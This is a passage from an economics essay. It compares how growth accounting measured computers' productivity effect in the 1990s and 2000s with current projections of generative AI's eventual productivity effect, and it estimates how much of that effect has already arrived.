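### The same sum in 2000

Oliner and Sichel repeated their 1994 calculation for computer hardware with data up to 1999.

| Period | Hardware's share of income | Growth of hardware stock (% a year) | Contribution to output growth (points a year) |
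|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.0% | 31.4 | 0.28 |
| 1991–95 | 1.4% | 17.5 | 0.24 |
| 1996–99 | 1.8% | 36.0 | 0.62 |

Multiplying the first two figures in each row gives nearly the same contribution (1.4% × 17.5% is about 0.25 points). The small differences arise because Oliner and Sichel calculated the contributions year by year.

The contribution more than doubled after 1995, although hardware still earned less than 2% of income. Compared with 1991–95, the rise in that share alone would have raised the contribution to only about 0.3 points, and the faster growth of the hardware stock alone would have raised it to 0.5. Most of the increase therefore came from the stock's faster growth, which followed a faster fall in prices. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, report that computer prices fell by 15% a year in 1990–95 and by 28% a year in 1995–98.

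Oliner and Sichel were right in 1994, and their new estimate of computers' contribution in the early 1990s was still small. Their calculation measured what computers had contributed so far, and it became a poor guide to the future when computer prices began to fall faster. An analyst who repeated the calculation every year and tracked them would have seen the change as it happened.

Labour productivity growth rose by about 1.05 points between the two halves of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attributed 0.46 points to firms using more information technology (hardware, software and communication equipment) and another 0.26 points to large efficiency gains at the companies that made computers and the chips inside them. Together these account for about two thirds of the acceleration.

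### A wide range of estimates

Economists using similar data disagreed about the contribution of hardware. Oliner and Sichel compared their estimate with three others, by Karl Whelan, Michael Kiley, and Jorgenson and Stiroh.

| Study | Period | Contribution (points a year) | Main difference from Oliner and Sichel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whelan | 1996–98 | 0.82 | Computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them |
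| Oliner and Sichel | 1996–98 | 0.58 | |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 1996–98 | 0.36 | Broader measure of output, and new equipment counts only after a year |
| Kiley | 1985–98 | −0.27 | Installing computers disrupts other work |

Jorgenson and Stiroh put the contribution at 0.46 points in the published version of their paper. Kiley's result resembles the early part of a J-curve. In his model, installing computers costs more than they produce while investment is booming, and the contribution rises to about half a point a year when the boom ends. Oliner and Sichel objected that much of the cost of computers, such as support, training and maintenance, continues after installation.

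They also made a bottom-up estimate for online commerce, similar to the estimates of AI's effect that start from time saved. If online sales in 1999 were $135 billion, a generous figure, and selling online used 10% fewer resources, the saving was $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Over four years, that was well under 0.1 percentage points a year. The estimate was probably about right for 1999, but like the estimate of electricity's coal savings, it gave no indication of what firms would gain later by reorganising.

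### Makers or users

Robert Gordon argued in 1999 that computer makers accounted for the whole improvement in trend productivity. Their labour productivity grew by 25.1% a year before the end of 1995, when they produced 0.9% of output, and by 35.1% a year afterwards, when they produced 1.5%. Their contribution to productivity growth therefore rose by 0.3 percentage points (1.5% × 35.1% − 0.9% × 25.1%). Gordon estimated that the underlying trend also rose by 0.3 points, so he attributed none of the rise to firms that used computers. He attributed most of the remaining acceleration to the business cycle.

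A few months later, the October 1999 revision changed this result, which had been Gordon's strongest claim. With the new data, his estimate of the rise in trend was about 0.5 points, 0.2 points more than computer manufacturing could explain.

Jorgenson and Stiroh reached a similar but less extreme view. They estimated that TFP growth had risen from 0.34% a year in 1973–95 to 0.99% in 1995–98, and traced much of the gain to the industries that make information technology. Finance, insurance and other services had invested heavily in computers, but their productivity growth remained slow. Jorgenson and Stiroh found little evidence that the gains were spreading to industries that use computers, though they noted that the output of these service industries is hard to measure.

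Users did gain later. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, find that technology producers added less and less to TFP growth after 2000. Wholesale and retail trade got a substantial boost before 2004, partly because companies reorganised the supply chain from factory to shop to cut stock, waste and staff. An estimate from data ending in 1998 could not have included most of this gain.

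### The end of the boom

Byrne and colleagues put business labour productivity growth at about 3.25% a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth then slowed by more than 1.75 percentage points. If the earlier pace had continued, business output in 2015 would have been 24% larger. TFP growth had already fallen in 2004–07, before the financial crisis, so the crisis did not cause the slowdown.

About two thirds of industries slowed. John Fernald, who co-wrote the paper, interprets this as a return to normal after an exceptional period of gains from information technology. In his view, firms had already made the easiest improvements by the mid-2000s.

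Nobody in 2000 gave a date for the end of the boom. Jorgenson and Stiroh came closest to identifying what would end it, warning that continued growth depended on rapid progress in making computers and chips. Official prices for information technology investment fell by 6% a year during the boom and by only 1% a year after 2004, so this indicator changed at about the right time. But Byrne and colleagues argue that official indexes understate recent falls in hardware prices, which would make part of the change a measurement error.

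Oliner and Sichel expected a sizable part of the technology's extra contribution to last for "the next several years". This was a reasonable forecast, since the boom continued for about four more years, but they did not predict what came after. Gordon was right that the faster growth would not be permanent, but it outlasted the 2001 recession, so the business cycle was not the main cause of it. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, he later treated the whole period as a one-off.

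### Whether the slowdown was a measurement error

Search engines, smartphones and social networks spread just as productivity growth slowed, which led some economists to argue that the statistics were missing the gains. Byrne and colleagues tested this and point out that the statistics also missed large gains in the 1990s, so measurement errors can explain the slowdown only if they have grown.

Correcting the prices of computers, communication equipment and software, and counting more kinds of intangible investment, raises growth after 2004 but raises growth in 1995–2004 by more. The United States made far more of its own computer equipment in the earlier period, so errors in equipment prices had a larger effect on measured output. With the corrections, labour productivity growth slowed slightly more than the official figures show. The slowdown in TFP growth, about 1.25 percentage points,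 hardly changed.

Global trade and new methods of extracting oil and gas were also hard to measure. Statisticians had understated the growth of imports during the boom, which made GDP growth look about 0.1 points a year too high. After 2004, the missed gains from oil and gas extraction amounted to about 0.05 points a year. Both corrections reduce the slowdown only slightly.

Free online services are the strongest part of the case for mismeasurement. Search engines and social networks benefit their users in ways that GDP leaves out, but Byrne and colleagues argue that these services mostly improve people's leisure time, as television does, and don't make businesses more productive. They also estimate that the gains are too small to make up for the productivity slowdown. Their argument depends on whether leisure counts as part of the economy, so anyone estimating a technology's final effect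 has to decide whether to include it.

The decline was also large in manufacturing, utilities, and wholesale and retail trade, where statisticians measure output relatively well. Together with the price corrections, this makes it unlikely that measurement errors explain most of the slowdown.

### How the methods scored

The table counts the lag from the end of 1995, when the acceleration began.

| Method | Conclusion | Speed-up of 1995 | Slowdown of 2004 |
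|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with electricity (David, 1990) | A revival would come | Five years early, without a date | No warning |
| Data on firms (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1994) | Computers paid off at large firms | About a year early | No forecast |
| Companies' stories (Federal Reserve, 1995–96) | Productivity was rising despite the data | Less than a year late | No forecast |
| Comparison of industries (Stiroh, 1998) | Computers raised labour productivity but not TFP | More than two years late | No forecast |
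| Growth accounting (Oliner and Sichel, 1994 and 2000) | Small contribution, then a large one | About four years late | No warning |
| Growth accounting and prices (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) | Gains depended on progress in computer making | About four years late | Named a condition, without a date |

Company anecdotes and firm-level data were available first because they did not depend on the national accounts, but they were also the easiest to misread. There were probably enthusiastic companies in 1985 too, and the firm studies could not show when the gains would be large enough to affect the whole economy. Growth accounting was slow, but it showed how much computers contributed to growth and why.

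Its four-year lag comes partly from when the data were revised and partly from the date of the last study. Trend tests might have been quicker, since Kahn and Rich's model needed only about two years, but Kahn and Rich built it already knowing about both episodes.

### Whether the computer's effect is complete

The surge of 1995–2004 is over, but the effect of computers is not complete. Bontadini and colleagues found that software is still a major source of American productivity growth, and Byrne and colleagues allow that gains in services such as health care and education may still come. Because AI runs on computers, how complete the effect of computers is depends partly on whether AI's effect is counted as part of it or as that of a new technology.

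That choice changes the realised share in earlier years. Oliner and Sichel's figures allow a rough estimate. In their figures, using information technology and making computers together contributed 0.62 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1974–90, 0.69 in 1991–95 and 1.41 in 1996–99. The total contribution since 1974 was therefore about 9 points by the end of 1987 and 14 points by the end of 1995.

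The final total is based on the assumptions that the 1996–99 pace continued until 2004 and that the contribution then either stopped or returned to about 0.65 points a year, close to its rate before the boom.

| Contribution after 2004 | Final effect (points) | Realised share, 1987 | Realised share, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 33% | 52% |
| 0.65 points a year until 2025 | 40 | 22% | 35% |
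| 0.65 points a year until 2045 | 53 | 16% | 26% |

These shares are uncertain because growth accounting leaves out gains that spread between firms and most of the uncounted capital that went with software. It also credits computers with all the output of computer capital, although firms would have bought other equipment without them. But in every row, a substantial part of the effect had arrived by 1987. The statistics included it, but Solow could not see it because a slowdown with other causes hid it.

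An adoption rate would have overstated the realised share for computers. Surveys of computer use at work suggest that the rate was roughly 32% in 1987, or 58% of its 2003 level. That 58% is about two to four times the realised share in the table. For electricity in 1919, the adoption rate overstated the realised share by a factor of at least five. Because the size of the error differed between the two technologies, dividing AI's adoption rate by a fixed factor would not give a reliable realised share.

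## Estimating AI's eventual effect and the share that has arrived

No fixed factor converts an adoption rate into the share of AI's eventual effect that has arrived, so estimating that share requires a separate projection of the eventual effect. Published projections vary widely. Bontadini and colleagues cite a 2024 review by OECD economists in which AI's boost to annual labour productivity growth over the next decade ranges from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points. Many forecasters start from the same theorem but disagree about the numbers to put into it.

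### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a result that lets economists move from one activity to the whole economy. In an efficient economy, a small improvement in one activity raises TFP by

rise in TFP = activity's share of GDP × cost saving in that activity

For an industry that sells to other industries, the weight is its sales divided by GDP. For a task, it is the task's share of total costs.

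If translation makes up 5% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.5%. In an efficient economy, this holds whichever jobs the freed translators take, because an extra dollar's worth of labour adds the same value everywhere.

The formula is accurate only for small changes. If translation became 90% cheaper, the formula would give a gain of 4.5%. The true gain would be about 4.7% if the economy needed a fixed amount of translation per unit of output, and 12% if people bought so much more translation that it kept its 5% share of costs. The formula also leaves out new products, better quality and faster research.

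### Acemoglu's projection

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to ten years of generative AI. Using the exposure ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, he estimated that AI could do most of the work in tasks worth 19.9% of GDP. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, or tasks worth 4.6% of GDP. Experiments with early AI tools suggested that they cut labour costs by about 27% on average. Labour is a little over half the cost of the exposed tasks, so using AI would cut their total cost by 14.4%.

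19.9% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66%

TFP would be 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise more, by about 1.1%, because firms add capital when productivity improves.

Acemoglu then lowered the TFP estimate because the experiments mostly covered tasks that AI learns easily. People can check the results of these tasks objectively, while other tasks depend on judgement and context (International Center for Law & Economics, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, 2026). In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55% over the next decade, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026).

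### Larger projections from the same method

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used Acemoglu's formula in 2025 and got a much larger result than he did. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon projects that AI will make TFP and GDP 1.5% higher in 2035. The gain roughly doubles over the following twenty years, to just under 3%, and reaches 3.7% in 2075.

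The two estimates of exposure differ because Acemoglu and Arnon interpreted the same scale differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories and gave a score of 0.5 to those in which AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. Acemoglu took the score to mean 50% and excluded these tasks. Arnon used the original definition, counted them at 70%, and gave more weight to tasks that AI could do almost entirely. Arnon's choices raise the exposed share of GDP from about 20% to 40%.

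Arnon keeps Acemoglu's estimate that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating, which puts the affected share of GDP at just under 10%. He expects that share to grow to about 15% over two decades, and labour cost savings to rise from 25% to 40%. The 25% is an average of seven studies, but some of them did not measure costs. One found that jobseekers who used software to write their résumés were 8% more likely to be hired.

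Arnon's projection keeps rising slightly. The industries most exposed to AI have faster productivity growth, so as they become a larger part of the economy, overall growth stays higher by a little under 0.04 points a year. This extra growth accounts for almost all of the rise between 2055 and 2075.

OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief reached a figure between Acemoglu's and Arnon's. In Bontadini and colleagues' rough version of the calculation, 30% of tasks are exposed to AI, firms profitably automate 20% of those, and costs on the automated tasks fall by 30%. Multiplying these gives 1.8% over ten years, or 0.18 percentage points a year.

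Goldman Sachs economists expect far more, projecting that AI will raise American labour productivity and GDP by 15%, according to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, a 2024 news report. They assume that AI will eventually automate 25% of all work tasks. Using 25% instead of 4.6% in Acemoglu's formula would raise his result only to 3.6%. The rest of the gap comes from larger savings per task, new work for the people AI frees, and a capital stock that grows to match.

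In 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the share of jobs AI could displace over ten years from 6–7% to over 9%, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). The bank now assumes that each 1% of productivity growth from technology destroys 0.5% to 0.6% of jobs over the following two years. At 0.6%, a 15% productivity gain would displace 9% of jobs, so the higher estimate is consistent with a roughly unchanged productivity forecast.

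In January 2026, Anthropic economists projected another large gain, of 1.8 percentage points a year, which fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 points after adjustments for failed tasks and bottlenecks. *AI Economics* (2026) compares this projection with Acemoglu's and notes that both use Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu's evidence implies that AI makes people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast at a task, while Anthropic's data on the use of Claude imply 9 to 12 times.

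### A projection from investment

Bontadini and colleagues don't count tasks. They divide the economy into a sector that creates software, research and other intangible capital, and a sector that uses it. If AI makes the first sector improve faster than the second, labour productivity growth rises by

boost = share × advantage × (1 + 1 / labour's share)

Here "share" means intangible investment as a share of output, and "advantage" means the extra TFP growth in the sector that creates it. The US calculation uses a share of 15%, an advantage of 2.5 points and a labour share of 0.6, which gives 1 percentage point a year. For Europe, a share of 10% and an advantage of 1 point give about 0.3 points.

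The advantage is the weakest of these inputs. TFP in software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in American business as a whole in 2012–17, and 4.7 points faster in 2017–24. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the increase to generative AI, but ChatGPT came out near the end of the second period. Their alternative estimates range from 0.07 points a year, with a small share and a small advantage, to 2 points. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell from the model how long the economy would take to reach the faster rate.

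| Projection | Horizon | Published figure | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | TFP up 0.66% | AI affects 4.6% of GDP |
| Arnon | 2035 and 2075 | TFP and GDP up 1.5%, then 3.7% | AI affects 10% to 15% of GDP |
| OECD economists | Ten years | TFP up 1.8% | Firms automate 6% of tasks |
| Goldman Sachs | Ten years of widespread adoption | Labour productivity and GDP up 15% | AI automates 25% of tasks |
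| Anthropic economists | Ten years | Labour productivity up 0.7 to 1.2 points a year | AI does tasks about ten times faster |
| Bontadini and colleagues | None | Labour productivity up 1 point a year (US) | Software keeps improving 2.5 points a year faster |

### How the assumptions have fared

Survey data from 2026 already contradict one of Acemoglu's inputs. He expected AI to affect 4.6% of GDP after ten years. In the second quarter of 2026, American workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their work hours and reported saving another 2.2%, so it was involved in work that would otherwise have taken about 8% of their time. Using AI while working is not the same as automating a task, but Acemoglu also based his estimate of the cost saving on people who used AI as an assistant.

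His 23% came from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, which estimated how often it would pay a firm to have a computer vision system, software that interprets images, built for a particular task. The figure had little to do with language models, which need much less setting up for each task and have fallen quickly in price since 2023. If all current use of AI fell on exposed tasks, it would already cover about 40% of Acemoglu's 19.9% and about 20% of Arnon's 40%. The second share is close to the level Arnon expected firms to reach eventually.

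The exposure ratings are based on language models from early 2023, which answered questions but could not carry out long tasks. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that newer models complete increasingly long software tasks, and that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year. More work would probably be rated as exposed today, particularly in the middle category, which Acemoglu and Arnon disagree about.

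The assumed saving per task has held up well. Workers in the 2026 survey saved 0.35 hours for every hour they spent with AI, which shortens the work by 26%, almost the same as the 27% Acemoglu assumed. A review by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found average productivity gains of 15% to 30% in real workplaces. The much larger speedups Anthropic reports are for tasks that people choose to give Claude, so they are a poor guide to work as a whole.

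Arnon's timetable already looks slow. He based it on earlier technologies, which 40% to 50% of workers were using after a decade. Generative AI reached 39% of workers in three and a half years. The early projections therefore underestimated how much work AI would be used for, but were about right on how much time it would save on that work.

### When AI speeds up research

All the task-based projections leave out AI's effect on research and invention. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu presents an estimate of AI's whole macroeconomic effect after excluding the channels that matter most. Arnon says his projection omits innovation, new products and new kinds of work.

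Evidence that AI can do research has grown since those projections. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, as one sign that AI is already speeding up research. A proof adds nothing to GDP by itself, but AI systems that can find one may also help design drugs, materials and better AI. Bontadini and colleagues call the last of these a flywheel, because AI that helps write software and build models lowers the cost of the next AI system.

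If this loop raises the long-run growth rate, AI's total effect has no finite limit, and the share that has already arrived shrinks with each year added to the forecast horizon.

Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to improve research but are unsure by how much. Researchers disagree about whether these models learn the underlying structure of what they describe or only rules of thumb, and a system that learned only rules of thumb would struggle to discover new scientific laws.

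### Putting the figures in one unit

The survey-based estimate of AI's effect so far, up to 1.8%, is stated in different units from the projections by Acemoglu, Arnon and the OECD economists, but it can be compared directly with them. It assumes that workers have no more equipment than before, so it measures extra output from the same labour and capital, which is the same as a rise in TFP.

Goldman Sachs's 15% also includes output from the capital that firms add as productivity rises. With labour at about two thirds of costs, the part that doesn't depend on new capital is about 10%. Dividing 1.8% by 15% gives 12%, but the comparable figure is 10%, which gives a share of 18%. The figures from Anthropic and from Bontadini and colleagues need the same adjustment.

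Three values for the effect so far cover the evidence.

- The 1.8% is correct only if workers judge their savings accurately and use all the saved time productively. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, which reprints an article from The Economist, does a similar sum and gets a boost to productivity growth of 0.25 to 0.5 points over one year. The article calls this almost certainly too generous because it counts all the time saved.
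- A value of 0.6% allows for exaggerated reports, leisure, rework and bottlenecks. The size of the discount is a guess.
- A value of 0.1% represents the near-zero reading from TFP. Adjusted for utilisation, American TFP grew by only 0.07% over the year to early 2026, so the effect would be close to 0.1% if AI had produced all of that growth and nothing before it.

The projections should also be compared with past booms from general-purpose technologies. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, notes that these booms added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. By the end of such a boom, output per hour is 10% to 35% higher than it would otherwise have been.

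At the high end, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projects growth of 10% to 20% a year, according to Princeton's (2026) summary of a talk by the economist Nicholas Bloom. After ten years, output would be two to five times as large as it would be with growth of 2% a year.

### The realised share

The shares below are original arithmetic. None of the forecasters published them.

| Projection of the final effect | Final effect with capital unchanged | Share if 1.8% has arrived | Share if 0.6% has arrived | Share if 0.1% has arrived |
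|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, ten years | 0.66% | 273% | 91% | 15% |
| Arnon, 2035 | 1.5% | 120% | 40% | 7% |
| OECD economists, ten years | 1.8% | 100% | 33% | 6% |
| Arnon, 2075 | 3.7% | 49% | 16% | 3% |
| Anthropic economists, ten years | 5% to 8% | 21% to 38% | 7% to 13% | 1% to 2% |
| Bontadini and colleagues, ten years | 7% | 26% | 9% | 1% |
| Earlier general-purpose technologies | 7% to 23% | 8% to 26% | 3% to 9% | 0% to 1% |
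| Goldman Sachs | 10% | 18% | 6% | 1% |
| Growth of 10% to 20% a year, ten years | 75% to 270% | 1% to 2% | under 1% | 0% |

The middle column of shares is the most plausible, because the 1.8% is an upper limit and the 0.1% comes from a single year of noisy data. Acemoglu's projection is probably too small a denominator, since AI already reaches more work than he expected it to within ten years. Amodei's projection is for later AI systems that could transform research, so it is the wrong denominator for the technology of 2026. Projections between these two, of roughly 4% to 10%, give a realised share of about 5% to 15%. Without the discount that reduces 1.8% to 0.6%, the share would be about 20% to 50%.

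### Shares above 100%

A technology's effect so far cannot exceed its final effect unless some of the effect later disappears. A share of 273% therefore means that the numerator and the denominator are inconsistent.

Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will eventually save about 1.2% of labour (4.6% × 27%), but workers already report saving 2.2% of their hours, 1.8 times as much. Almost all of that difference comes from the share of work that AI reaches. The conversion for the survey also values saved hours 20% above the average and gives labour a larger share of costs, which together multiply the ratio by about 1.5, bringing it to 2.7.

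If workers' reports are right, AI has already delivered nearly three times the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. For his total to be right, at least 63% of the reported time saving must have failed to become output. The survey can't show which is true because it measured time, not output.

Estimating the current and final effects with different methods can greatly change the realised share, even when the result looks plausible. Dividing the gain implied by workers' reports by Arnon's final effect of 3.7% gives a share of about half. But Arnon estimates that AI added 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and will add 0.09 points in 2027. Assuming a value between those for 2026 and adding it to the 2025 figure gives a total effect of about 0.06% so far, or under 2% of the final effect. A consistent calculation uses the same definition of AI-assisted work, the same saving per task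 and the same treatment of capital for both the current and final effects.

### Which input matters most

The baseline uses Arnon's long-run assumptions that AI affects 15% of GDP and saves 40% of labour costs there. Multiplying these figures by labour's two-thirds share of costs gives a final effect of 4%. The effect so far is 1.8%, so the realised share is 45%. The table replaces one input at a time with the extremes of the evidence to show which uncertainties matter.

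| Input | Range | Realised share | Change from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect so far | 0.1% to 1.8% | 2.5% to 45% | 18-fold |
| Share of GDP that AI affects | 40% to 4.6% | 17% to 147% | 9-fold |
| Saving in labour costs | 90% to 25% | 20% to 72% | 4-fold |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.67 to 0.53 | 45% to 56% | 1.2-fold |

The estimate of the realised share depends most on AI's effect so far, although this is the only input that concerns the past. Even with 0.6% as the low value for that effect, the realised share changes threefold. Researchers could narrow this range now by measuring what people produce with the hours they save.

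Among the assumptions about the future, the share of work that AI will affect matters most. Estimates differ by a factor of nine between Acemoglu's 4.6% and a case in which firms use AI for every task on Arnon's list. Better measurement today cannot settle the share, because it depends on later systems and on which uses firms find worthwhile. Repeated surveys can rule out low values, and have already ruled out 4.6%.

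Very large savings per task matter less than their size suggests. A 90% saving means AI does the work ten times faster, as in Anthropic's data on Claude. Hulten's formula is unreliable for changes that large, and people would still have to do the remaining 85% of the work at the old speed.

Errors in the inputs can also compound. The realised share is 0.4% with the lowest effect so far and the highest values for the future, and over 200% with the highest effect so far and the lowest values for the future. The choice of horizon widens the range further, since Arnon's final effect for 2075 is two and a half times his figure for 2035, and a lasting rise in growth would push the share towards zero as the horizon lengthens.

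### Where economists place AI

Economists who think most of the effect lies ahead mainly cite the delays of earlier technologies. A Goldman Sachs economist cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* pointed out that computers took about 15 years to really show up in the data. Baily and colleagues note that computing costs were already falling steadily by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came some fifty years later. They think the pace now depends on how quickly firms that were not digital from the start can reorganise.

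Goldman Sachs's own forecasts also suggest that AI is at an early stage of diffusion. In *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, the bank's economists expected AI to add 0.4 percentage points to annual US GDP growth by 2034. Fortune reported that in March 2026 the bank saw no meaningful effect on productivity across the economy. If the 15% gain is right and almost none of it has arrived, the realised share is close to zero.

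*AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, however, that in October the bank expected AI's boost to the American economy to peak soon. The forecast probably refers to spending on data centres, and a peak in that spending would not mean that the gains to users had peaked. The same article reports that Apollo's Torsten Slok found no financial payoff from AI outside the big technology companies, which suggests that those gains have barely begun.

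Bloom argues that managers' expectations may be the best data available, because forecasts vary so much and there is no clear historical precedent. In his survey with Yotzov and colleagues, executives reported that AI had little effect over the past three years but expected it to double productivity growth over the next three. By their account, almost all of the effect they expect by 2029 has yet to arrive. Managers' record of forecasting AI is mixed, though, since firms at first overestimated how much they would use it.

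Acemoglu also expects the gains to come slowly, but thinks they will be small. Syverson thinks it is too early to say where AI is on its J-curve, and suggests watching how long the faster productivity growth lasts. The longer it lasts, the more plausible it is that AI is an important cause.

Brynjolfsson thinks AI has begun to raise productivity growth. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here* describes his bet against Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s. Growth averaged 2.1% from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, so Brynjolfsson will win if it averages more than about 1.2% for the rest of the decade. Productivity grew faster than that in the 2010s, so he could win even if AI adds nothing more.
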